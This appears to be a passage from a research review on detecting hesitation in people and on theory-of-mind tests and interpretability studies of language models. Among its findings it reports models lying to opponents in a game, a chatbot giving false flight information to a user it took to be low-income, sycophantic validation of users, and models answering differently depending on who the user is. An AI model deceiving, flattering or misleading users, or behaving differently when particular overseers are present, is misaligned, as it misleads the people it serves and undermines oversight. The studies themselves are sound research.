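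Words can be good evidence of mixed feelings, as when a person says "I keep meaning to join a gym, but I never do." But they also reveal which prompt the person was answering, and some prompts were designed to produce ambivalence. A program could use this as a shortcut by recognising the topic of procrastination and answering yes. Martins and colleagues gave their system the question type directly, as one of their additional measurements. These measurements raised the score only when the system used the full set, and then only from 0.705 to 0.710. A fairer test would compare answers to the same prompt, so that the topic would reveal less.

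A system that responds during a conversation would also need to detect when the doubt appeared. In the tests by González-González and colleagues, the best combination of face, voice and words reached an average precision of 0.26 for individual frames, while a random ordering would score about 0.20. These were simple baseline systems from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but the experts' low agreement on individual frames limits how accurately anyone can measure improvement.

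### Pauses with other causes

People who have already made up their minds can still pause because of a slow connection, a second language, a disability, fatigue or politeness. None of these studies tested whether its method can distinguish any of these causes from indecision, though some of the methods offer partial protection against confusing them.

The slow connection should be the easiest to correct for, because software can measure the delay and subtract it. If a video call delays sound by 0.3 seconds in each direction, an instant reply arrives 0.6 seconds after the question ends, which is a long pause by the standard above. The BAH recordings cannot show how well this correction works, because the participants answered prompts alone rather than talking with a live partner.

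When someone is speaking a second language, the BAH instructions tell the experts to ignore hesitation about wording or about answering the question. This is the right distinction, but the experts had to make it by ear. Their list of cues includes filler sounds and repeated words, though according to the instructions, repetition may come from searching for the right expression. Martins and colleagues' measurements of speaking speed draw partly on earlier research that used automatic speech recognition to grade language learners' fluency. A low speaking speed could therefore reflect either limited vocabulary or doubt. The published information about BAH participants includes their country of birth but not their first language, so researchers can't directly check whether programs flag second-language speakers too often.

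Disability can cause a system to detect hesitation wrongly or to miss it. BAH lists stuttering as a cue, although its instructions define it as involuntary, and a person who stutters may do so while saying something they are sure about. In the assembly study, a worker with limited mobility might stay below the speed threshold throughout a handover, while a tremor could keep an undecided worker's hand above it. The study's participants were young adults from a university, and the paper reports no test of either case.

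Comparing people with their own usual behaviour helps when their difference from others is constant. CF-Net adjusts its measurements for each speaker, which should stop it from treating every slow talker as hesitant. It scored 0.736 in the 2026 final, in the middle of the table. Fatigue is harder to handle because it changes during the day. If a system learned a worker's usual speed in the morning, it would mistake ordinary afternoon tiredness for hesitation. If it kept updating the usual speed, it would gradually stop detecting the hesitation of a worker who had been unsure for hours.

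Politeness is the hardest to distinguish from hesitation, because a person who lets someone else go first may move exactly like one who can't decide. The context can sometimes explain a pause. *Sequential annotations for naturally-occurring HRI* (2023) describes a woman who took 6.6 seconds to begin answering a robot that had offered to help her. A transcript shows several seconds of silence and then a question to her companion. The video shows her turning her head and upper body towards the companion 0.4 seconds after the offer, while her legs still point at the robot. The researchers interpret this as a sign that she intends to turn back and reply. She may still have been unsure what to ask for, but she had not ignored the robot or lost interest. Human analysts worked this out by going through the recording moment by moment, and a system that measured only the silence could not have done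 so.

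## Stories and games: theory-of-mind tests for language models

The analysts at the end of the last section could see the woman turn to her companion, but they couldn't check what she believed. Written stories avoid this problem because the writer decides what the characters believe. Psychologists have tested children with such stories since the 1980s, and researchers now use both stories and games to test language models.

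### The bag that became transparent

In a typical false-belief test, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out to buy snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. Where does David think the wine is? The right answer is the garage, because he did not see Marta move it. Children usually learn to answer such questions between the ages of four and six.

Another version involves a bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". Someone who finds the bag and reads the label will expect chocolate. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. The person can now see the popcorn, so they should no longer expect chocolate. In many such examples, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, passed the original test but answered the altered one as if the person still had a false belief.

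Ullman was replying to the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who had suggested the same month that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) recount the dispute in *Understanding Large Language Models*. For the published 2024 version of Kosinski's study, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75% of these, about as many as six-year-olds do.

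Also in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on a large set of existing tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did better on irony. But its training data probably included many of these tests. When another team wrote questions from scratch, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on every task.

A later analysis of Ullman's altered stories found that many of the models' errors had little to do with beliefs. The models had failed to work out that someone can see into a transparent bag, and they often answered correctly once they were told this explicitly. That is a fair defence of their reasoning about beliefs. But a machine that deals with real people would have to work out for itself what they can see, which is a large part of working out what they believe.

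Sclar, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory of Mind*, used a program to build stories from simple events, such as people moving objects or leaving a room. The program uses a search method called A* to look for combinations that a model is likely to get wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy fell as low as 9% on the resulting stories. Because the stories were chosen to be hard for the model, this figure does not estimate its accuracy on ordinary ones. It does show that a model with a good average score can still fail nearly every time on some stories. Sclar and colleagues partly blame poor state tracking, meaning that the models lost track of where things were, a problem that can arise even when a story doesn't require reasoning about beliefs. Training on such stories raised scores on established tests by up to 29 points.

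### What the statistics of language can teach

The wine story comes from Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. They tested 41 models whose weights are public to see how much of this ability a system could learn just from which words tend to follow which. They used 12 stories with 16 versions each. In half of the versions, the first character is present when the object moves and so knows where it is. A model that always names the original place would therefore score 50%.

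Each story ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "David thinks the wine is in the". Trott and colleagues checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "garage" or "fridge". 14 models' answers depended reliably on what the character had seen. Models were right 56.4% of the time on average and the best reached 74.5%, compared with about 83% for 613 people who each read one story. Models with ten times as many adjustable parameters scored about 8 points higher on average, but a separate group of larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, did no better than the best 13-billion-parameter ones.

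Trott and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities only partly explained people's answers. For every model, what the character had seen still affected people's answers in ways the model's probabilities did not account for.

Both people and models were more likely to name the original place when the last sentence began "David thinks the wine is in the" than when it began "David looks for the wine in the", whatever David had seen. The size of the effect in people was near the middle of the models' range. This is probably because people often say "he thinks" when they suspect he is wrong, so the word hints at a false belief. A test that always uses "thinks" therefore gives away part of the answer.

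This study is good evidence about what fairly small models learn from text, but it doesn't establish the limits of what language models in general can do. It leaves out the leading commercial models, and none of the models it tested could write out their reasoning before choosing a word.

### Remembering what someone used to believe

Most of these stories come with a question about the one belief a character has at the end, but in a conversation, beliefs change. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) gives the example of Alex, who wants a table for an anniversary dinner and assumes that the restaurant takes same-day bookings. The manager explains that bookings need 24 hours' notice. The test questions are what Alex believes now, what Alex believed before, and when the belief changed.

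Six models answered 5,794 four-option multiple-choice questions about such conversations. They were right 64% of the time about the current belief and 68% about when it had changed, but only 28% about the earlier belief, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing. The strongest model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, scored 71% on current beliefs and 41% on earlier ones.

A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored only 12% on questions about earlier beliefs. A model that had forgotten them would guess and get about 25%, so something must have led Llama to a wrong answer. In the published example, one of the wrong options is the new belief, which would be an easy one to choose by mistake. Nguyen and colleagues likewise suggest that recent information displaces earlier information.

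This weakness would cause problems in tutoring. A student who has just understood a rule may still have a page of exercises based on the old misunderstanding, and the tutor has to remember that misunderstanding to make sense of the mistakes. However, most of the six models date from 2024, and no people took the test for comparison. Language models also wrote the conversations and checked the questions, so some of the errors may come from faulty questions.

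### Mary and the mouldy crisps

A model might also correctly identify what someone believes but fail to work out what follows from it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once it is told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers.

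| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest of the 21 models Gu and colleagues tested. It was nearly perfect at naming what the character knew, but it did worse than o1-preview, which is about a year older, on the other two questions.

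The scores in the last column are often far below 50%, so the models were not answering at random. GPT-4o labelled the character's action unreasonable in about 85% of the stories, apparently because it relied on what the reader knows rather than what characters like Mary know. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Its reasoning did not address how the neighbour could know about the snake.

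But the design may exaggerate the gap. In every story the character is unaware of the problem, so the right answer to the first question is always no, and the right answer to the last is always that the action was reasonable. A model that said no to everything would score 100% on the first question and 0% on the last. Trott and colleagues avoided this by including versions in which the character knows about the problem.

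A bias towards "no" cannot explain the whole gap, because the middle question offers a choice between two actions. Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the character knew raised its accuracy from 67% to 97% on actions and from 25% to 84% on judgements. GPT-4o also improved with a reminder, but still got most of the judgements wrong. So the models could often draw the right conclusion when the prompt included the relevant belief, but they failed to supply it themselves.

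Saxena, Janzen and Maaß repeated the test in October 2026 with three small open models (*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*). Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters recognised what the character knew in 99% of cases but predicted the action in only 29%. With a reminder, it predicted the action in 63%.

One solved example of the same type of story raised it to 66%, but accuracy on judgements fell from 26% to 14%. If the example had taught the model to consider what the character knows, both scores should have gone up. The model probably picked up something narrower about how to answer.

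The exact scores also depend on the method. Gu and colleagues tested the same Llama model and reported 55% on judgements, about twice the score that Saxena and colleagues found. Gu and colleagues let models write an answer, whereas Saxena and colleagues took the option to which the model assigned the higher probability. Neither study includes the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains in those models.

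### Ask, tell or pass

A model that answers questions about a story has nothing to gain or lose. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) made the model a player in a game with one teammate, B, and two opponents. Players put objects into containers, move them, and enter and leave the room. At the end, the model learns which player must name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns that player's team 1 point. Before that player answers, the model may ask another player something, tell another player something, or pass. Asking or telling loses half a point.

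Suppose B puts an apple in the bag and leaves, and someone then swaps the apple for a ball. If B has to say what is in the bag, the model should tell B about the ball, since the message loses half a point but B's correct answer gains a whole one. If B saw the swap, the message would lose half a point and gain nothing. So the model has to work out whether a teammate is wrong, and distinguish teammates from opponents. It also has to recognise when its own information may be out of date because it left while others were still in the room.

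Ackerman ran 26 scenarios, ten times each, on 28 models. When the models had to act immediately, those released before mid-2025 did no better than chance. Some newer ones matched people at judging what others knew, but none could reliably tell when they themselves might have missed something. When models could reason in writing first, the best were almost perfect on everything. The human comparison involved only ten people, recruited through online AI safety groups, so it mainly shows that the game is playable.

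Further tests on some of the more successful models help explain the mistakes they made when acting immediately. They were right 99.7% of the time when asked directly where the teammate falsely believed an object to be, but in the game they correctly handled the difference between a teammate with a true belief and one with a false belief only 64% of the time. Models that acted immediately were especially prone to telling the answerer things that this player already knew, or that would help the other team. That might be partly because developers train chatbots to give people information.

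The models' failure to notice their own ignorance was different. Even when Ackerman asked about it directly, they were right only 62% of the time, so they often missed it altogether rather than noticing it and failing to use that information. A car would make the same mistake if it treated a person hidden behind a bus as still standing where its cameras last detected them.

The models that reasoned in writing also lied to opponents more often and more effectively. The rules allowed lying but did not suggest it. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the study lied less than their predecessors, possibly because of changes in training. The section on experiments on influence covers attempts to influence real people.

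### Choosing the same word as a stranger

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested whether two copies of a model could coordinate without communicating. Their game is based on the Schelling point, an option that people converge on because each expects the other to find it the natural choice. One copy plays a tailor and the other a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win if they choose the same one.

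The intended answer depends on who knows what:

- If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "stitches", which suits both.
- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, both should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor should realise this.
- If neither knows the other's profession, both should choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either.

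Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, coordinated on the intended word nearly every time in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models did so in only about 20% to 30% of games when the knowledge was one-sided. That is poor, though better than the roughly 6% expected if both players chose at random. When neither player knew anything about the other, even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble unless instructed to think about what the other player knew. The other models mostly failed, usually because at least one player chose the word that fitted its own profession.

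Rocca and colleagues conclude that only frontier models (the most advanced ones) can do this. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only full-sized frontier model they tested, and nearly all the others were much smaller. Each model also played only ten games for each combination of situation and instructions.

The third situation is also less clear than it was designed to be. A surgeon who sees "fabric" and "stitches" on the list could reasonably guess that the other player sews for a living, and might then choose "stitches". No people have played the game, so nobody knows whether they would agree on "bicycle".

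### Working together in a simulated house

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) placed several copies of a model in a simulated house. Each copy had private information, could enter only some of the rooms, and could send a limited number of messages. One copy might know which object to move but be unable to enter the room where it belongs, so it has to decide whom to tell. To separate such problems from ordinary difficulties with finding and moving things, the software first ran each task with all private information shared and rejected the task if the copies still failed.

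An AI agent wrote two sets of tasks, standard and hard, using earlier tasks as examples. For the hard set, a larger share of these examples were tasks that current models had failed. After attempting the tasks, each agent answered questions about what another agent knew. The table shows average success per attempt for four of the seven models.

| Model | Standard: task done | Standard: belief questions | Hard: task done | Hard: belief questions |
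|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

The paper's main result is that on the hard set every model scored 0% at completing tasks, while the models averaged 45% on the belief questions. These scores are not directly comparable, because the task score required a model to complete the same task in all three attempts, while the belief score is an average over single attempts. If all tasks were equally hard, a model that succeeds in 6.7% of attempts would succeed three times in a row only about 0.03% of the time, so a score of zero is not surprising.

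The table gives a fairer comparison and still shows a wide gap on the hard tasks. But on the standard tasks, both Gemini models completed the task more often than they answered the belief questions correctly. Reporting a belief is therefore not always easier for models than acting on it. Part of the gap on the hard set probably comes from how the tasks were chosen, because using examples of tasks that models had failed to complete would lower the completion rate without necessarily making the belief questions harder.

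The agents could do the tasks when they shared all their information, so the low completion rates are still informative. Juneja and colleagues attributed 93% of a sample of failures to coordination problems, such as agents withholding useful information or ignoring what a partner couldn't do.

### GPT-5 against people

A player may also need to work out how far ahead an opponent is thinking. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied this with two games in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. Mentalisation here means using theory of mind to guide one's own choices.

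In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking otherwise. Over 150 rounds, a computer playing the employer learned from the player's choices and accounted for what the player might expect. On a scale from 0 to 1, people earned 0.545 per round on average and GPT-5 earned 0.533, which is not a significant difference.

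GPT-4.1 earned only 0.371 because it shirked in about 95% of rounds. When instructed to predict the employer's choice first, it earned 0.556. DeepSeek's model and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more with this instruction, but better predictions cannot explain their gains, because DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. The two models may have benefited from varying their choices, since the employer could easily exploit a player who nearly always shirked.

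The other game was rock-paper-scissors against three computer opponents, for 40 rounds each. The simplest did not model the player. The next predicted the player's moves, and the most sophisticated also allowed for the player trying to predict its moves. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. People did slightly worse as the opponents became more sophisticated, whereas GPT-5 did slightly better. By contrast, Llama-2 failed to exploit an opponent that always made the same move, as described earlier in this report.

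Sohail and colleagues then fitted mathematical models to the players' choices to estimate how many steps ahead each player was reasoning. By this measure, GPT-5 stayed one step ahead of every opponent, while people did so clearly only against the simplest. But players who adapted their depth of reasoning more accurately did not score significantly higher in any of the groups, so it is uncertain whether this ability made GPT-5 win.

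GPT-5 also had an advantage because its instructions listed the last ten rounds, whereas people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. The opponents were programs that followed fixed rules. A player can exploit such rules without any idea of another mind, as the table-keeping program in Riemer and colleagues' experiment did. GPT-5 could adapt very well to these opponents, but a fairer contest would give people the same list and more time.

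### What the writer has already done

The street scene from the beginning of this report could be written as a test question: "Maya steps into the road. A van hides the approaching car's brake lights from her, and she steps back. Does Maya know that the car is slowing?" This question is easy because the writer has already picked out the few details that matter and left out the cyclist, the dog and the other eleven pedestrians. The writer has also interpreted a few frames of blurry movement as "steps back" and stated what Maya could not see.

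A machine at the kerb would have to do all this itself, and the earlier sections showed how unreliable the individual steps are. A story's writer also shows readers what is important by mentioning it. Nobody would write about mould in a can of crisps unless it mattered, but a machine in a shop would have to work out which of thousands of cans mattered without that help.

In Ackerman's experiment, the models' accuracy at telling true from false beliefs rose from 64% to 97% when a plain list of what each player knew or believed replaced the account of people coming and going. Even the original account was a tidy description in words, which named every object and mentioned every exit.

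MMToM-QA, a test that Chuanyang Jin and colleagues published in 2024, replaces some of the written description with video. The model receives a video of a person looking for something in a simulated home, along with text about the rooms and the person's actions. It must then choose the more likely of two statements about what the person wants or believes. For example, someone who walks past an open shelf and opens a closed cupboard probably wants something that is not on the shelf and thinks it may be in the cupboard.

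People did well on this test, while the general-purpose models of the time did little better than guessing. A system that combined a language model with inverse planning did much better than those models but worse than people. All these models are now old. The test is also much simpler than watching people on a real street, because its simulated people always move with a purpose and the text names many of the objects and actions.

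## Inside the models: how they represent beliefs and users

A language model that answers a false-belief question correctly may have worked out what the character believes or may have used a shortcut, and the answer is the same either way. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine the computation that produces the answer.

### Reading and editing

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which dozens of layers revise in turn. Researchers can train a small separate program, called a probe, to recover some property of the text from these activations. For example, they might record the activations at the end of 1,000 stories, in half of which a character ends up with a false belief. The probe learns a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is high for false beliefs and low for true ones,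 and the researchers then test it on new stories. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that probes can recover many other properties, including a good deal of grammar.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations while the model is running and check whether its answer changes. They can replace some activations with ones recorded while the model read another story, or add a list of numbers that pushes them in a chosen direction, such as towards "false belief". They also need to try a random push of the same size, because any large enough disturbance can change an answer.

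### The barista's milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used both methods in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each story came with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They trained one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true, and another to predict whether Noor believed it.

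Zhu and colleagues probed the attention heads of Mistral-7B, a small language model. These heads carry information from one part of the text to another. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was actually true. Probes on most heads could not detect what Noor believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right over 80% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations in various directions while the model answered two-option questions about what characters believed.

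| Push | Accuracy when the character saw the change | Accuracy when the character did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96% | 30% |
| Away from "true in reality" | 84% | 49% |
| Towards "true for the character but false in reality" | 85% | 66% |

The third row shows why probing alone is not enough to tell whether a direction affects the model's answers. A probe could read the character's belief along this direction, but pushing the activations along it changed almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the much stronger signal about reality overpowered it. Pushing the activations along the direction that separated the two points of view doubled the model's accuracy on false beliefs.

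With this push, Mistral gained 33 points of accuracy in the second column and lost 10 in the first. The two changes would have been equal if the push had merely made the model favour outdated answers regardless of what the character saw, so Mistral must have been making better use of what the character saw. When the model had to predict a character's action, the same direction raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 30% to 40%. Results for another small model, DeepSeek-7B, were weaker. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose by 27 points, but the share of stories it got right in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%.

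*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) tested models that take video and found that linear probes on their attention heads could also separate true beliefs from false ones. Most of this evidence comes from scenes with figures in a two-dimensional grid, where it is far easier to tell who can see what than on a street.

### A signal that something is out of date

These studies found activations that carry information about beliefs, but not whether the model has special machinery for beliefs. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, addressed this with three kinds of question:

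- **Belief:** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue. The owner moves it to Juniper Lane, either in front of her or after she has left. Where would she go to find it?
- **Photograph:** Somebody photographs the truck before or after it moves. Where does the photograph show it?
- **Code:** A Python program makes either an independent copy of a list or a second name for the same list, then changes an item in the original. What is that item in the copy, or under the second name?

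Each case involves a belief, a photograph or a copied list that either still matches the world or no longer does. Photographs and lists have no minds, so parts of a model that represent only minds should not respond to them.

The experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, the main model in the study, worked as follows:

1. Sahin and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one respect. In some pairs, the answer changed but Alice's belief was up to date in both prompts, or outdated in both. In others, her belief was outdated in only one prompt but the answer stayed the same. For example, she might miss the truck's move away from Elm Avenue in one prompt and see it arrive there in the other.
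2. They took the output of one attention head from the first prompt, inserted it while the model processed the second, and measured how the model's preference between the two locations changed. They repeated this for all 1,920 heads.
3. They compared the heads that mattered for each kind of pair and each kind of question.

One group of attention heads, mainly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, signals whether the belief has diverged from the world. Another, mainly in layers 36 to 46, retrieves the answer. Adding each head's separate effects for a change in the answer and a change in the divergence predicted its effect when both changed, with a correlation of 0.98. Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, also had separate groups of heads for these two functions.

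The pattern of divergence heads was similar for all three kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and 0.87 between beliefs and code. To test whether the signal itself was shared, Sahin and colleagues calculated the average difference in the outputs of 22 divergence heads between outdated and up-to-date cases, separately for each kind of question. They then used the resulting directions to push the model towards the wrong answer.

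They measured the effect in logits, the raw scores a language model gives to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. A lead of 1 logit makes one word about 2.7 times as probable as another, and a lead of 2.3 makes it about ten times as probable. Directions taken from photograph prompts moved the answers to belief questions by 23.2 logits more than random directions did, and directions taken from belief prompts moved them by 20.9 more than random. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the questions' own direction.

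| Direction taken from | Belief questions | Photograph questions | Code questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief prompts | 100% (20.9 logits) | 68% | 36% |
| Photograph prompts | 111% (23.2 logits) | 100% | 39% |
| Code prompts | 75% (15.6 logits) | 23% | 100% |

In the first column, the direction taken from photographs, which had nothing to do with minds, moved answers about beliefs at least as well as the direction taken from beliefs. Its small lead is probably unimportant. The other two columns show that the signal is only partly shared, since code directions had less than a quarter of the full effect on photograph questions.

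Even a large shift in logits does not always change the answer. In a separate experiment, Sahin and colleagues edited the activations just before most of the answer-fetching heads. This shifted answers to false-belief questions by 13.5 logits on average, but the model switched to the other location in only 5% of cases, presumably because the right answer had led by more than that. On true-belief questions, a smaller shift of 5.4 logits switched 31% of the answers.

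The edit also changed where the answer-fetching heads attended. When Alice had missed the move, they attended more to Elm Avenue before the edit and more to Juniper Lane after it. Undoing this change reversed 21% of the shift on false-belief questions and 58% on true-belief ones, compared with 5% and 7% for other heads. So the divergence signal works partly by directing the later heads to the old or the new location.

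The heads might instead only be signalling "choose the first location", since the outdated location always comes first in the stories. Sahin and colleagues tested this with code prompts that had the answer in the same position whether or not the list was a copy. Inserting the heads' outputs still moved the answers at least about 90% as much as before.

### Is this theory of mind?

On one reading, these models have no theory of mind, or at least none that a simple false-belief test can reveal, because they pass by checking whether an old record still matches the world, as they would for a variable in a program. On the other reading, theory of mind is built from general parts. Someone who works out a friend's age from a birth year uses the same subtraction as when working out change in a shop, and nobody concludes that they don't understand ages. An outdated belief is an outdated record, so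 it would be odd if a model did not use the same mechanism for both.

The human brain seems to work differently. A region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to stories about false beliefs than to matching stories about false photographs, maps or signs, although researchers dispute how specialised it is. Its activity reflects what a person is thought to represent, whether or not that is true. By contrast, the divergence heads respond to whether something is outdated, whatever kind of thing it is. But brain scans, like probing, show what a region's activity correlates with, not what would happen if someone changed it. People may also use general mechanisms for much of the task.

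The second reading is more persuasive as a description of the parts, but the study does not show that the parts together amount to theory of mind. Before the divergence heads can signal anything, the model has to determine that Alice could not see the truck move or, for a photograph, when someone took it. Sahin and colleagues did not identify where this happens, and it is a natural place to look for processing specific to minds. They mention that Nikhil Prakash and colleagues had found a signal based on whether one character can observe another's actions. Many models also failed to determine what someone could see when the bag was transparent.

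Sahin and colleagues accept that belief-specific processing may still exist, since failing to find it does not show that it is absent. Their stories follow only three templates, each with one believer and one change. If Alice and Bob believed different things, a signal that something is outdated would not be enough, because the model would also need to represent whose belief was outdated. The study did not test wants or intentions, which a car at the kerb would also need to infer.

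### A chatbot's estimate of its user

A chatbot may represent its user similarly to how it represents characters in a story. Language models first learn to predict text, and Anthropic points out that continuing a forum discussion requires simulating the participants' goals and personalities. A model that has learned to do this might well form an estimate of the person typing to it.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such an estimate in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot. They had no suitable set of real conversations with labelled users, so they used language models to play users of known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Probes identified these attributes in 94% to 98% of new simulated conversations.

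Chen and colleagues then changed the estimates and asked the chatbot 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 compared the answers produced by opposite edits and matched them to the right edits 93% to 100% of the time. A different set of probes was slightly better at reading the attributes but worse at changing the answers, which GPT-4 matched correctly 80% to 93% of the time. This is another sign that the best place to read a property may not be the best place to edit it.

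Some effects of the edits were troubling. When asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights, even though a user's income doesn't affect which flights exist.

Chen and colleagues displayed the estimates on a dashboard next to the chat, with controls for changing them, and asked 19 people to try it. After six messages, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all 19 people had at least a college degree, and 11 were women. Assuming that nobody was over 64, always guessing "adult woman with a college education" would have been right 86% of the time.

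The dashboard was useful even when the estimate was wrong. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses and could see that the chatbot had classed him as female. Three participants received more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Many liked the controls, though five were uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred about them. In a follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found similar estimates in several other chatbots with public weights, along with evidence that these estimates influence the answers.

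Slides for Rachel Metzgar's unpublished *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI* describe a study of whether a model represents its conversation partner as a human or an AI. In 2,000 conversations, the same Llama 2 chatbot was told which kind of partner it had. The best probe identified the partner type from the chatbot's activations 79.5% of the time. When "a human" or "an AI" appeared in the instructions only as a code word, the best probe reached 55%, so the first probe was not just detecting those words. Shifting the activations towards "human" or "AI" changed 13 of 21 measures of the chatbot's language, including how many questions it asked.

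### From invented users to real ones

Artificial conversations tend to make facts about the user obvious. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that openly stated something about the user. The probes for one Llama model had an F1 score of 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.70 there. That advantage is partly expected because their training data was closer to the test, but the drop shows that a near-perfect score on artificial conversations is a poor guide to performance on real ones.

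It is also hard to check a probe for a chatbot's beliefs about its user, because the right answer is whatever the chatbot assumes, even if the assumption is false. Holmov and colleagues used the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user as the standard. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead used "revealed belief", which they infer from the model's behaviour. For example, if a chatbot tells someone to renew their driving licence at an office in Tokyo, it evidently assumes they live in Japan.

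Choi and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, and tested it on real conversations. Its answers matched the users' actual gender 61% of the time, and the gender the other model assumed, judging by its behaviour, 73% of the time. The test covered only gender and one small model, because the researchers could not find suitable questions for other attributes and models. When asked to write a story about the user, for instance, the models nearly always made the character female.

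Editing can also change more than researchers intend. Holmov and colleagues compress the model's estimate of the user into 128 numbers, then write them into a copy of the model that has not seen the conversation. In the Llama model, editing these numbers changed 78% of answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 13% for a random edit, but it also changed 37% of answers about other attributes. Someone who used such a control to correct a chatbot's estimate of their age might unknowingly change its estimate of their education too.

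### What the user seems to want

Age and education are fairly stable, but a chatbot also has to infer what a user wants right now. Holmov and colleagues report that changing a model's estimate of the user's intent changed whether it refused the same harmful request.

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, linked such estimates to flattery. They asked models to state their assumptions about people asking for advice, and "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers. They trained probes to predict these assumptions from the activations of two Llama models. Pushing the activations away from assumptions such as "wants emotional support" made the models less likely to validate whatever the user had said.

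Pushing a model towards the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made its answers vaguer, contrary to what Cheng and colleagues expected. GPT-4o or Gemini supplied the labels for some probes, so these probes may have found what other models would assume about a message rather than what Llama assumed. The researchers acknowledge that their directions may capture related features of the wording, and that they have not identified a unique internal assumption.

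They suggest that learning from conversations between people leads chatbots to overestimate users' desire for comfort. When posts asking "am I in the wrong?" were addressed to other people, 68% of responses said the writer wanted reassurance or empathy. The figure was 54% when participants imagined asking an AI the same question. But the first group judged what someone else wanted and the second what they would expect themselves, which could explain part of the difference. A second test with more closely matched questions found a difference in the same direction.

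Some flattery does not depend on an accurate estimate of the user. According to MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, researchers gave five models two weeks of people's real conversations. Four of the models became more agreeable when giving personal advice, but the conversations made models echo users' political views more only if the models could accurately infer those views.

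Outside researchers cannot probe the leading commercial models because their weights are not public. They can read some of the reasoning these models write before answering, but it may omit the influence of who the user is. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave 24 models details about the user's identity. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, 22 models were less confident that they would do what they had just said they would do. The difference was statistically significant for 16 of them.

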